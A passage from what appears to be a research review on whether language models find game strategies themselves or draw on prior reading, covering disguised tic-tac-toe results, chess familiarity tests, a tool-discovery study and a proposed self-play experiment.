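| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% |

The disguise made two of these models play worse, but all three often recognised the game from its rules. A model that recognises tic-tac-toe can use anything it has read about it. The percentages in the last column are minimums because a model may recognise the game without naming it. The near-perfect play of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite suggests that it could also work out good moves without recognising the game. These models did not learn through self-play, so the experiment is relevant to how to control for prior exposure to a game, but not to whether self-play discovers strategies.

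*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the words in a game's rules with meaningless symbols, models could still predict fairly well how the game would unfold. The models therefore probably did not need to have read similar descriptions of the games, but predicting a game means following its rules, which is easier than finding a strategy.

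The choice of disguise can also distort the results. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested whether language models can discover tools, giving the items new names in every game. When the names were pronounceable nonsense words, one model imagined a fantasy game around them, including objects and victory messages that did not exist, but still solved 24 of 40 games. It solved none of 40 with another set of names, which it could not keep track of. A failure in a disguised game may therefore reflect the labels more than an inability to discover.

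In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on chess positions that varied in familiarity. They used 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 reached through random moves, and 500 with the pieces scattered over the board. The models' moves got worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no step-by-step reasoning, the OpenAI models did no better on the scattered positions than a player choosing legal moves at random.

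Scattered positions might also be harder for other reasons, but the rules are the same in every position, so the rise in illegal moves is more informative. These results mostly concern models on low reasoning settings, and more reasoning improved their play, but the results still show that a strong move in a well-known position is poor evidence that a language model worked it out.

The most complete control for prior exposure would be a model that had never read anything. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play instead of from text. It improved on all six tasks tested, each of which required working out a rule from a few examples, such as adding numbers or picking the largest. The study shows a way to remove prior exposure, but its tasks did not involve game strategy, so it does not test what such a model would discover in a game.

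None of these studies combines self-play in a strategy game with a check that the model had not already read about the strategy. Researchers could do this by designing a new game after a model's pretraining had ended and identifying a strong strategy that is not obvious from the rules. Before self-play, they would test whether the model used the strategy or could describe it when asked. If it could do neither, and the strategy then appeared during self-play, there would be good evidence that the model had found it, although it might have adapted a similar trick from another game.
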